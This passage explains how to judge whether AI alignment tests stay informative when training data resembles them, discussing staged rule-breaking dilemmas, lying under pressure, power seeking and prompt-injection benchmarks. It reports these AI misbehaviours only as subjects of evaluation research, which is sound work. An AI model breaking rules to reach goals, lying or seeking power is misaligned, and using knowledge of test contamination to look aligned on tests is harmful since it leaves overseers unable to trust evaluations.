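*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) proposes a stricter rule for agents that improve themselves. The evaluator gives the agent only an accept-or-reject result for each change, and sets its standard of proof to limit the total risk of error over every possible sequence of decisions.

These guarantees apply to new questions of the same kind. New questions can therefore make a test reliable again after repeated selection has made it unreliable, but they don't help if training has covered the test's whole design, as with the close copies of Anthropic's dilemmas.

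### Measuring distance from training

There is no standard unit for how far a test is from a model's training data. The essay *Broadening the training set for alignment* argues that calling a test "in distribution" or "out of distribution" is too crude, because what matters is how far the test is from the training data and in what respects. For a network trained on forks with three to five tines, a two-tined fork may match the training examples in material, lighting and angle but fall outside their range in number of tines, the one respect that matters.

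Comparing training and test data feature by feature is a reasonable start. This table does so for Anthropic's experiments:

| | Staged dilemmas (test) | Close copies | Advice data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who faces the dilemma? | The AI | The AI | The user |
| What must the model do? | Choose an action | Choose an action | Give advice |
| What is the temptation? | Break rules to reach a goal | Break rules to reach a goal | Break rules to reach a goal |

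The test is further from the advice data than from the copies in two respects, and equally close to both in the third. A test of a different kind of misconduct would be even further from the advice data.

Making a hidden benchmark more different from the public ones does not always make it a better test. A model that lies under pressure may have a different problem from one that lies because a user told it to, so fixing the first problem need not affect the second. Chen and colleagues therefore required each hidden benchmark to involve the same cause of failure as the public ones but in a different setting. For power seeking, they used unseen games from the same benchmark. For prompt injection, they chose tasks in which the model uses tools. This is a larger change, so a gain on these tasks is better evidence of a general improvement than a gain on the unseen games.

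Researchers can also measure how far a test is from the training target by training a model with a narrow fix and seeing whether its test score improves. Chen and colleagues' single-benchmark method for prompt injection greatly improved the score on its own benchmark, but barely improved the score on a second and worsened it on a third. The second and third benchmarks were therefore far enough from the target to show that the fix was narrow. If both scores had improved, the benchmarks might have been too close to the target, or the fix might have been broader than expected, so researchers would have needed other evidence that it was narrow.

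The distance between the test and the training data also has to be checked for each model, because developers change their training data. According to Kutasov and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 are the only released models that Anthropic trained on close copies of the staged dilemmas. A low rate of misconduct in those dilemmas is therefore weak evidence about these two models, but stronger evidence about Claude Opus 4.5.
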